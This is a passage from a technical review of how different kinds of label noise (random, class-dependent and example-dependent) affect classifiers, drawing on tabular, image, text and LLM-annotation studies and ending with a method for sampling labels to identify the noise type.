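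The case for boosted trees is based on averages over all the settings that Jackson and colleagues tried. As NCAR noise rose from 0% to 30%, FT Transformer lost an average of 2.2% of its accuracy across those settings, but only 0.8% with the best one. Boosted trees varied less across settings. This was also true under biased noise, where the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0% for XGBoost and 6.2% for FT Transformer. FT Transformer's average accuracy also fell further.

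Under both types of noise, FT Transformer does well with good settings, and boosted trees are less sensitive to their settings. The ranking seems to depend at least as much on tuning as on the type of noise. Jackson and colleagues suggest that attention may help FT Transformer by giving less weight to corrupted features, but they did not test this.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer change of order. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables. Given a new table with some labelled rows, they predict the missing labels without further training. Biloš and colleagues tested two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, along with XGBoost and a small neural network, on 24 datasets.

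Labels were flipped by two rules, both of which produce NNAR noise. One rule targets rows in dense regions, where each row is similar to many others. The other targets rows near the decision boundary. The rules were designed as attacks, but they depend only on where the rows lie in feature space.

| Classifier | Accuracy with clean labels | Points lost, flips in dense regions | Points lost, flips near the boundary |
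|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 88.8% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | 88.2% | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| XGBoost | 86.3% | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Small neural network | 85.0% | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The small network loses the least when the errors fall in dense regions and the most when they fall near the boundary. It overtakes XGBoost in the dense-region test (82.2% against 81.5%) but stays behind it in the boundary test (82.1% against 84.0%). Only comparisons within a column are reliable, because the two rules may flip different numbers of labels. Even there, many of the confidence intervals overlap.

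Biloš and colleagues suggest that the dense-region result arises because TabPFNv2 behaves roughly as if similar labelled rows voted on each new case, so a wrong label on a row that resembles many others can affect many predictions. The foundation models still had the highest accuracy in both tests, so the most accurate model was not the one whose accuracy fell least.

Other recent tests of these models use only NCAR noise. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, found that TabPFN's AUC stayed high when they flipped up to 35% of labels at random. Their artificial table had 6,000 rows and 16 features, only two of them informative. *TabPFN* (2025) also used artificial data and found that equal flip rates in both classes reduced the model's performance only slightly, while linear discriminant analysis was not robust.

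*TabICLv2* (2026) found that, on six real datasets, its model tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods when up to 50% of the training labels were replaced with random ones. Since some random replacements are correct, at most about 25% of the labels were wrong. We can't tell from any of these three results how the models handle errors concentrated in one group.

### Fairness between groups

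Because overall accuracy can hide harm to one group, Jackson and colleagues also measured fairness. One of their measures, equality of opportunity, compares the share of true 1s that the classifier finds in each group, and equalized odds also compares the rates of false alarms. Predictive parity compares how often a prediction of 1 is correct. For each measure, a larger gap between groups means less equal treatment.

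Biased noise widened most of these gaps. The average increase was 0.216 for equality of opportunity, as if a classifier that had found 80% of true 1s in both groups now found 80% in one and 58% in the other. The increase reached 0.348 for equalized odds. Predictive parity changed noticeably for some models but barely for others.

These changes in fairness often did not show up in accuracy or AUC. On the unemployment data, accuracy stayed near 97% while the equality-of-opportunity gap for logistic regression rose to about 0.79. On the public insurance and income data, ResNet became much less fair with little change in AUC. On the hospital mortality data, however, AUC fell sharply while fairness scores stayed fairly stable.

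Part of this result follows from the design. Jackson and colleagues put the errors in groups defined by characteristics such as race, age or poverty, and then measured the gaps between such groups. An algorithm that learns from labels that wrongly mark 30% of one group as 1s will treat that group differently. The experiment shows that the effect can be large and may not show up in accuracy, but it doesn't show that NNAR noise in general is unfair. Labeling errors on blurry photographs, for example, need not affect any group of people more than another.

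NCAR noise can affect fairness as well. Flipping 30% of labels at random in the college data nearly doubled the support vector machine's equalized-odds gap between colleges with many veterans and other colleges, from 0.065 to 0.124. On the hospital readmission data, the same rate of noise slightly reduced the gap. Jackson and colleagues think whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on how common each class is within each group, because random flips hide more of the signal where one class is rare.

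The study reports increases of up to 700% in some gaps, but a gap that starts small can grow by that percentage and remain small, as when it rises from 0.01 to 0.08. Methods built for fairness can look stable under noise because they perform poorly even with clean labels. FairEG, for example, lost between 0.8% and 3.6% of its AUC under biased noise, but its AUC with clean labels was already 24% below CatBoost's.

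### Image experiments

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* compared all three types on images in 2020, several years before *Fault Lines*. It used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and included two forms of NNAR noise. Locally concentrated noise flips the labels of whole clusters of similar pictures, while similarity-based noise relabels the pictures that most resemble another class. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels.

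| Noise rate | NCAR | NAR | NNAR, locally concentrated | NNAR, similarity-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 25% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| 65% | 85% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

Up to a noise rate of 35%, NAR noise does almost no more damage than NCAR noise, while similarity-based noise lowers accuracy by 13 points more. At 75%, NAR noise is the most harmful type, probably because an NAR matrix can make one wrong label more common than the right one throughout a class at such rates. Similarity-based noise affects the least certain images first, so the most typical members of a class can keep their correct labels.

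The order of the two forms of NNAR noise was reversed on CIFAR-100. With 35% noise, an ordinary network got 52% right under both NCAR and NAR noise, 38% under similarity-based noise and 31% under locally concentrated noise. The drop in accuracy from NNAR noise therefore depended on the generator, at 14 points for similarity-based noise and 21 for locally concentrated noise.

In 2022, Oyen and colleagues compared NAR and NNAR noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To avoid matching the noise to a trained classifier, they based it on image hashes, short codes that are similar for pictures that look alike. For NAR noise, they swapped labels between classes whose average codes were close. For NNAR noise, the chance of an error depended on how close a picture's code was to the average code of another class. They also varied whether the errors in a class went to one, two or five wrong classes.

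They tested four methods for coping with label noise. Two of them, CleanLab and Co-teaching, also appeared in their simulations. The others were MixUp and symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when the errors went to one wrong class:

| Method | 20% NAR | 20% NNAR | 40% NAR | 40% NNAR | 60% NAR | 60% NNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
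| CleanLab | 88.4% | 88.6% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 21.7% | 32.1% |
| MixUp | 90.6% | 88.7% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 12.3% | 41.8% |
| Co-teaching | 87.2% | 87.2% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 22.8% | 28.8% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 86.2% | 87.3% | 57.4% | 74.7% | 15.5% | 24.0% |

At 20% noise, accuracies under NAR and NNAR noise differ little, by at most 2.6 points across both datasets and all three spreads, and accuracy is sometimes higher under NNAR noise. At 40%, accuracy is lower under NNAR noise in 22 of 24 comparisons, by as much as 10 points. In one of the two exceptions, symmetric cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 is 17 points more accurate under NNAR noise.

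At 60% noise with one wrong class, the order reverses on CIFAR-10, and all four methods do better under NNAR noise than under NAR noise. Because the noise is above 50%, the typical picture in every class is more likely to have the wrong label than the right one under NAR noise. NNAR noise at the same overall rate can leave some kinds of picture mostly correct, so an algorithm can still learn from them. The reversal is less consistent on CIFAR-100, where two methods do better under NNAR noise and two do worse. On CIFAR-10, the reversal mostly disappears when the errors go to two or five wrong classes.

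In these results, the best method can depend on the type of noise. With 60% noise on CIFAR-10 and one wrong class, Co-teaching has the highest accuracy under NAR noise and MixUp under NNAR noise. The results don't show how much an ordinary network deteriorates, because all four methods try to correct for noise.

Co-teaching performed differently in the two image studies. In the 2020 experiment on CIFAR-100, it was the best overall of four correction methods and almost removed the differences between noise types, with accuracy between 55% and 57% for each. In the study by Oyen and colleagues, it was usually well behind MixUp at 40% noise. The studies used different networks, noise generators and competing methods, so neither gives a general ranking.

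### When the percentage refers to different totals

The result of comparing noise types can also reverse even when the classifier and the data stay the same. Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, studied classifiers that decide whether a 30-second pulse recording is good enough to use. They trained on about 78,000 recordings from intensive-care patients, of which 30% were bad, and tested on 2,683 recordings from 13 other patients.

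They compared random flips, flips from good to bad and flips from bad to good. Random flips are NCAR noise and the other two are one-sided NAR noise, so the study includes no NNAR noise. At a nominal rate of 50%, random flips looked by far the worst:

| | Random flips | Good to bad | Bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labels that are wrong | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Network using the raw signal | 73.3% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
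| Network using an image of the signal | 76.7% | 92.1% | 89.4% |
| XGBoost | 71.8% | 83.1% | 87.1% |
| Support vector machine | 61.4% | 77.2% | 81.3% |

The first row explains most of the difference, and it follows from the class sizes. 50% means half of all labels for random flips, but half of one class for one-sided flips. Once half of all labels are flipped at random, the labels contain no information, and a classifier could get 70% right by calling every recording good.

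When Ding and colleagues compared equal *numbers* of wrong labels for the raw-signal network, random flips did less harm than one-sided flips, up to about 10,000 errors. At 10,000 errors, bad-to-good flips lowered performance by about 9 points more than the other types. That many bad-to-good flips mislabel 42% of the bad recordings, whereas the same number of random flips would mislabel only 13% of each class. The result fits the theory of one-sided noise, according to which a class becomes hard to recognize as its flip rate approaches 50%.

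Ding and colleagues conclude that deep networks are more robust than older methods. Their networks were more accurate at almost every noise rate, but it is less clear that they lost less accuracy as noise increased. As random noise rose from 10% to 50%, the raw-signal network lost 23.6 points of accuracy and XGBoost lost 23.1. The classifiers also received different inputs. XGBoost and the support vector machine used features designed by experts, which could account for some of the difference.

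### Which findings hold across studies

Below the tipping point, evenly spread errors generally do less harm than the same number of concentrated ones. This holds for clothing images, pulse recordings and Khan and Misri's support messages. In the support messages, choosing plausible wrong labels instead of random ones more than doubled the loss. Eisenbürger and colleagues found the same pattern for boosted trees on a dataset of seven bean types. With 30% of the labels wrong, clean accuracy fell much faster during training when all the mislabeled examples from a class received the same wrong label than when the errors were spread over all classes.

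In the same experiments, the size of this difference also depended on when training stopped. At a noise rate of 10%, the trees at first predicted the true class for most mislabelled examples and only gradually learned the wrong labels. They predicted the wrong label as often as the true one after about 60 rounds when each class had a single wrong label, and after about 95 when errors were spread evenly. Each experiment was run only once, so the exact numbers may not repeat, but a study that stops training early would find a smaller gap between the noise types than one that doesn't.

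The image experiments also consistently show that moderate NNAR noise usually lowers accuracy more than NAR noise at the same rate. The size of the difference depends on the generator and the dataset, and at high rates NAR noise can be the more harmful of the two. *Fault Lines* is consistent with this finding but cannot confirm it, because its biased noise also depends on the class.

More training data helps with some types of noise but not others. In the 2020 experiment on clothing pictures with 35% noise, increasing the training set from 10% to 100% of the data raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under NCAR noise and from 76% to 89% under NAR noise. Under similarity-based noise, accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%. This fits the idea that more data can make up for a weak signal but not for labels that favour the wrong class.

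*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that a network trained on CIFAR lost accuracy as the noise rate rose, while another network trained on all of ImageNet lost none when 50% of the labels were incorrect. The networks had different designs, and the paper attributes a slight improvement on ImageNet to extra training computation, so dataset size may not be the only cause of the difference.

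For tabular data, the number of columns also seems to matter. In *Fault Lines*, classifiers tended to lose more accuracy under NCAR noise on datasets with more columns, with correlations of −0.75 for CatBoost, −0.73 for FT Transformer and −0.54 for the support vector machine. Jackson and colleagues calculated 40 correlations between dataset properties and changes in performance, and nine were significant, compared with about two expected by chance. All nine involved the number of columns or the ratio of columns to rows.

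There is less evidence for fine-tuned language models, which are models trained further on a specific task. Khan and Misri cite a comparison by Li and Sen of three model families on three tasks, in which wrong labels did more harm than grammatical or typing errors in the text. That comparison shows that label noise matters for these models, but not which type of label noise is worst.

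## Whether simulated noise resembles real label errors

Researchers added nearly all the errors in these comparisons themselves. To learn whether real labellers err in the same way, they need data with two sets of labels, one made carefully and one made in an ordinary way, such as by crowd workers, automatic rules or a language model. Where the two disagree, the careful label counts as the truth. Researchers can train a classifier on the ordinary labels to measure how much damage the real errors do, and train another with simulated noise at the same rate to see how much of that damage they would have predicted.

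### Three labels for every photograph

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, with three workers for each picture. They treated the original labels as correct but never used them to approve or reject anyone's work. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several versions. Each "Random" set uses one worker's label per picture, and about 18% of these are wrong. The "Aggregate" set uses a majority vote, which halves the noise rate to 9%. The "Worst" set uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three is wrong, for a noise rate of 40%. This version is partly artificial, because selecting the wrong labels requires knowing the right ones.

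For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each picture by choosing a broad group and then a class within it. About 40% of these labels differ from the originals, but not all of them are mistakes. For example, some pictures originally labelled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and workers tended to choose "man". For three classes (pine trees, shrews and streetcars), the most common label was a wrong one, so they were past their tipping point even though the overall noise rate was about 40%.

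Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors in CIFAR-10N depend on the image. They sorted each true class into five clusters of similar pictures, using the features of a network trained on clean labels. Under NAR noise, all five clusters in a class should have roughly the same mix of wrong labels. They compared the human labels with synthetic ones drawn from the same overall transition matrix, and found that the human labels differed between clusters by far more than chance would explain, with a p-value below one in a billion. The p-value overstates the evidence because all ten repetitions used the same human labels, but nine of the ten classes showed the effect separately.

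In CIFAR-100N, the pattern of human errors differed detectably between clusters of pictures in only about half the classes, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the errors may be class-dependent in the others. This inference is weak because each class has 500 pictures, or about 100 per cluster, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The errors also depended on who did the labelling. Wei and colleagues split the pictures into ten batches at random, so no batch should have been much harder than another. Yet in one of the Random sets, 28% of the labels in the third batch were wrong, compared with 13% in the fifth. They suspect that some workers deliberately submitted poor labels. Frénay and Verleysen's diagrams do not include the labeller, so none of the three noise types describes this pattern well.

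To compare the harm from each kind of noise, Wei and colleagues trained the same network on the human labels and on synthetic NAR labels with the same transition matrix. The table gives the drop in performance in percentage points.

| Label set | Wrong labels | Loss with human labels | Loss with synthetic NAR labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, Aggregate | 9% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10N, Random 1 | 17% | 7.9 | 1.9 |
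| CIFAR-10N, Worst | 40% | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 21.2 | 20.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the simulation reproduced only 16% to 41% of the loss caused by real label errors, even though it matched the rate at which each class was mislabeled as each other class. On CIFAR-100, it reproduced nearly all of the loss, and the remaining difference is within the variation between runs. This may be because CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrow classes, so a picture's class already gives a lot of information about what it looks like, and its features add less.

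The choice of labels also changed which method scored higher. ELR adds a penalty meant to keep a network from memorizing wrong labels. With the Worst labels, it classified 83.6% of the clean test pictures correctly, against 77.7% for ordinary training, but with the synthetic version of those labels it scored 81.9% against 86.7%. A researcher who tested ELR only on the simulated noise would have rejected a method that helps with the human errors.

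### Six sources of error in the same sentences

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, made a similar comparison for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and classifying each as a person, an organization, a place or something else. They collected six sets of labels for the same 5,885 news sentences, along with a carefully corrected set. The score is F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that are found. The noise rate is 100% minus the F1 of the labels themselves.

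Each set had two simulated versions, one that followed the transition matrix of the real errors and one that spread errors evenly. A large language model was trained on every version and tested on clean labels. It scored 94.0 when trained on the corrected labels.

| Source of the labels | Noise rate | Most common error | F1, real errors | F1, NAR simulation | F1, NCAR simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
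| Experts | 5.5% | Wrong type | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd, with the right label wherever anyone gave it | 15.3% | Missed name | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | Missed name | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Matching against a knowledge base | 31.3% | Missed name | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Hand-written rules and older models | 40.4% | Wrong type | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | Marking something that isn't a name | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

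Real errors lowered performance by 19.6 points on average, compared with 17.1 for the NAR simulation and 2.9 for the NCAR simulation. Someone relying on NCAR noise would have expected a drop of about 4 points from GPT-3.5's labels, but the actual drop was 31.

NAR simulation does much better here than on CIFAR-10, probably because so many errors run in one direction. A knowledge base that doesn't list a company will miss it every time, and a transition matrix can at least record that names often go unmarked. The exception is the expert labels, where the simulation predicted a loss of 0.3 points and the real loss was 4.2. For the rules, the simulation overestimated the loss. The noise levels also aren't matched exactly, because Merdjanovska and colleagues matched errors word by word. Counted by whole names, most of the NAR versions are noisier than the real labels, so the true gap is probably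 somewhat larger than 2.5 points.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also trained the model for much longer than usual and tracked what it learned. With simulated noise, its predictions at first agreed better with the correct labels than with the noisy ones, and it memorized the errors only later. With real errors, it fitted the wrong labels from the start. Methods that stop training early depend on that delay. Even when the researchers used the clean test set to choose when to stop, the average score rose by less than a point.

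### Differences between types of data

Photographs and news sentences are a small part of what people classify. In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) assembled 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series (measurements over time, such as heartbeats). They added only simulated noise, at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, so their experiments can't show which simulation is realistic, but they can show whether a result from one type of data holds for another.

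NNAR noise lowered F1 more than uniform (NCAR) noise on 14 of the 16 datasets with results, and the average difference across all 16 was about 3 points. NAR noise was less consistent. One of the two NAR generators did less damage than uniform noise on both text datasets but more on all five time-series datasets. On handwritten digits recorded as pen movements, average F1 was 44 under this generator and 63 under uniform noise. A ranking of NAR and NCAR noise by harm on images may therefore not hold for sensor data.

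Goswami and colleagues mainly wanted to compare four methods for finding wrong labels. These methods performed worse on NNAR noise, and on noise from the same NAR generator, than on uniform noise.

### Whether the noise type can be read off the data

A dataset shows how often each label occurs among similar examples, but not why. If 70% of a group of similar photographs are labelled "heron" and 30% "crane", the group may really contain both birds in those proportions, or some of the labels may be wrong. Any errors may occur at the same rate throughout the dataset or only in photographs of this kind.

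Programs that search for wrong labels have the same problem, because they typically flag any label to which a model gives a low probability. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* gives an example with two crescent-shaped classes, one of which makes up 10% of the data. Five labels in each class are wrong, but the ten labels that the detector rated most suspect all came from the small class. The model had low confidence on that class because it was trained on few examples of it. Adjusting the model's confidence to match how often it is right led the detector to flag examples from both classes.

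Other detectors add an assumption, for instance that similar examples have the same true class. A bird labeled "heron" is then probably mislabeled if similar birds are labeled "crane". But the assumption fails where the classes overlap.

CIFAR-10N has only three human labels per picture, too few to estimate each picture's flip rate even when the true labels are known. Wei and colleagues therefore had to assume that similar pictures share the same transition matrix.

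However, outside knowledge, such as the noise rate, can sometimes rule out a noise type. If 20% of the labels in a two-class dataset are known to be wrong and the noise is NCAR, the errors are unpredictable, so no classifier can be expected to match more than 80% of the recorded labels in new data. A classifier that matches 90% of them would show that the noise isn't NCAR.

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a test of NAR noise. They applied it to Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing pictures in 14 classes, some of which also have checked labels:

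1. Estimate the transition matrix and the class shares from the checked labels.
2. For each true class, take the probability of its most common recorded label, and average these over the classes by their shares. The result is 61.8%. Under NAR noise, a classifier can't be expected to match the recorded labels more often than that, so its error on them should be at least 38.2%.
3. Train a network on half of the pictures, using the recorded labels.
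4. Compare its predictions with the recorded labels of the other half. The error was 16.1%, which is 22.1 points below the supposed minimum.
5. Calculate how likely such a gap would be under NAR noise. With m held-out pictures and a gap of δ, the probability is at most e^(−2mδ²). For m = 500,000 and δ = 0.2212, this is less than 10^(−21,250).

The network could beat the limit only by learning which pictures get which wrong label. If 40% of cranes are labelled "heron" at random, a classifier can match at most 60% of the labels of true cranes. If the mislabelled cranes are exactly those photographed from far away, it can match every label.

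The tiny probability shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation assumes that the transition matrix is known exactly and that the held-out pictures are independent of the training pictures. The matrix is only an estimate from a small checked sample, and near-identical product photographs in both sets could also lower the error. Still, the estimated limit would have to be wrong by 22 points to remove the contradiction, so Clothing1M's noise probably isn't NAR. The test can't confirm that noise is NAR, because a weak network may miss a pattern that exists.

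*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about Clothing1M because a method designed for NNAR noise scored best on that dataset. This is much weaker evidence, since a method can score best for many other reasons.

### Labels written by language models

Language models also seem to make more errors on some kinds of content than on others. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a model may consistently misclassify certain topics, or do worse on some linguistic styles and demographic groups. It treats errors caused by ambiguous texts as random, whereas *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats them as systematic. Such errors are NNAR in Frénay and Verleysen's terms, because ambiguity is a property of the text.

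Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared label errors made by language models with simulated ones in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*. They asked Llama 3 to sort the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence into one of nine classes. About half of its labels were wrong, and the error rate varied widely between classes. Different language models also tended to confuse the same classes, which suggests that the errors depend on what the classes mean.

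They then trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on Llama 3's labels and on three kinds of simulated noise at a rate of 50%:

| Training labels | Accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 51.6% |
| NCAR noise | 65.1% |
| NAR noise with one wrong label per class | 41.0% |
| Simulated NNAR noise | 59.8% |

NCAR noise overestimated accuracy by 13 points, and NAR noise underestimated it by 11. The NAR result isn't surprising, because accuracy under that kind of noise drops sharply around a 50% noise rate. The NNAR simulation came closest but still overestimated accuracy by 8 points. Ye and colleagues note that its confusions changed considerably with the random seed, whereas the language models' confusions were similar to one another.

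The pattern was similar for data whose items form a network. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that a language model's wrong labels fell into a few plausible classes and were harder to learn from than noise that swaps fixed pairs of classes. For BERT, by contrast, noise that allows only one wrong label per class was the most harmful. The noise rate may explain the difference, since such noise becomes so damaging only near its tipping point.

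More data may not help much when a language model supplies the labels. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), classifiers trained on such labels stopped improving earlier than those trained on correct labels and did especially badly on rare classes.

At least one study is an exception. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognize answers that their source text doesn't support. The model's F1 was 66.3 with clean labels, 64.3 with labels from a language model and 63.1 with 15% random flips. It was 63.8 and 63.2 with two other sets of labels, whose errors came from annotators who disagreed with the final label. The researchers write in the introduction that errors that depend on the example hurt significantly, unlike random ones, but in the results they report no significant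 difference between the two. Even with clean labels, the model was right on only 73% of answers, so the task may have been too hard for differences in the noise to show.

The same study has clearer evidence that language models repeat their errors. The language model labeled about 75% of the answers correctly, and a detector that used the same prompt with three added examples was right for 74%. The two agreed on 93% of test answers, but they would have agreed on only 62% if their errors had been independent.

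NCAR simulation predicted the loss badly in two of these comparisons and reasonably well in one. The annotators were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and other models from 2024 or earlier, and current models surely make fewer mistakes. It seems likely that the remaining mistakes are more concentrated on difficult content, but this is an open question.

### What simulation is good for

Real labels mix the effects of the class, the image and the worker, and only a simulation can separate them. Wei and colleagues needed synthetic labels to show that the human errors in CIFAR-10N do more harm than their class pattern explains.

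Simulation also lets researchers choose the noise rate. A real dataset has whatever rate its labellers produced, and changing it usually changes the pattern of errors too. The Aggregate and Worst sets differ in how Wei and colleagues selected the labels, so the difference in accuracy between them isn't due only to the amount of noise. There is also no single kind of human noise for a simulation to copy, since error rates depend partly on how the labels are collected and filtered. A separate set of human labels for CIFAR-10's test pictures has only about 5% errors, partly because its makers removed inaccurate participants.

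A researcher can also easily draw simulated noise a hundred times and measure how much the result varies. Producing CIFAR-10N took 747 workers and was done only once, so nobody knows how much the result would change with another group of workers.

Researchers also know almost all the true labels in a simulation. Goswami and colleagues warn that the original datasets already contain errors, so a method can be penalized for correctly flagging an error that the researchers didn't add. This matters most when they add little noise. If 3% of a dataset's labels are already wrong and a researcher corrupts another 2%, most of the errors are scored as correct labels.

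These advantages hold for any noise type. They are a reason to simulate, but no reason to simulate only NCAR noise.

### What a small relabelled sample can reveal

Checking a random sample of a dataset's labels can show roughly which type of noise it has. The sample has to be random because a review of flagged labels, like the one by Northcutt and colleagues, leaves out the errors that the algorithm missed.

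Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 photographs of herons and cranes at random, and an expert labels them without seeing the recorded labels. The researcher also trains a model on the rest of the data and records its confidence on each of the 1,000 photographs. The table shows invented results and the number of errors expected if the noise were NCAR or NAR.

| True class | Model's confidence | Pictures | Wrong labels found | Expected under NCAR noise | Expected under NAR noise |
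|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | High | 450 | 18 (4%) | 58.5 | 40.5 |
| Heron | Low | 150 | 36 (24%) | 19.5 | 13.5 |
| Crane | High | 250 | 25 (10%) | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| Crane | Low | 150 | 51 (34%) | 19.5 | 28.5 |

The expected numbers in the last two columns are based on noise rates of 13% overall, 9% for herons and 19% for cranes. But the observed rate is six times as high for uncertain herons as for confident ones. A gap this large would occur by chance in far fewer than one in a million samples, so the noise is not at random (NNAR).

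The true class matters too. The error rate is 9% for herons and 19% for cranes, partly because more of the cranes are uncertain cases. If herons had the same mix of confidence as cranes, their error rate would be 0.625 × 4% + 0.375 × 24% = 11.5%. The difference in confidence therefore explains 2.5 of the 10 points, and the class itself accounts for the other 7.5.

The check works only if confidence is measured as the probability that the model assigns to its top-ranked class. The probability that it assigns to the *recorded* label would be low for most wrong labels even under NCAR noise, because they are wrong. The model also must not have trained on the pictures in the sample, since it could have memorized their labels.

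The expert's own mistakes can look like NNAR noise, because experts also struggle with unclear pictures. If the expert were wrong on 10% of the uncertain herons, the true error rate there would be roughly 17.5% instead of 24%, which would shrink the gap but not close it. A second expert could settle the doubtful cases.

The sample also has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%, the researcher needs about 200 pictures in each group, and for rates of 4% and 6%, nearly 1,900. In a dataset with 5% wrong labels, a sample of 200 would contain about ten errors, which is enough to estimate the noise rate roughly but not to identify the type of noise.

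If the error rates had been the same at high and low confidence, the noise could still have been NNAR, because errors can depend on features unrelated to a model's confidence. In the hypertension example from *Fault Lines*, the errors depended on poverty. It therefore also makes sense to sort the same sample by other recorded facts, such as the source of the picture or who labelled it.

The researcher can also use the four error rates to simulate noise in a comparable dataset with trusted labels. In one copy, they flip the labels of 4% of the confident herons, 24% of the uncertain ones and so on, and in another they flip 13% of all labels at random. The difference in clean accuracy between classifiers trained on the two copies estimates how far off a test with only NCAR noise would be for data like these.
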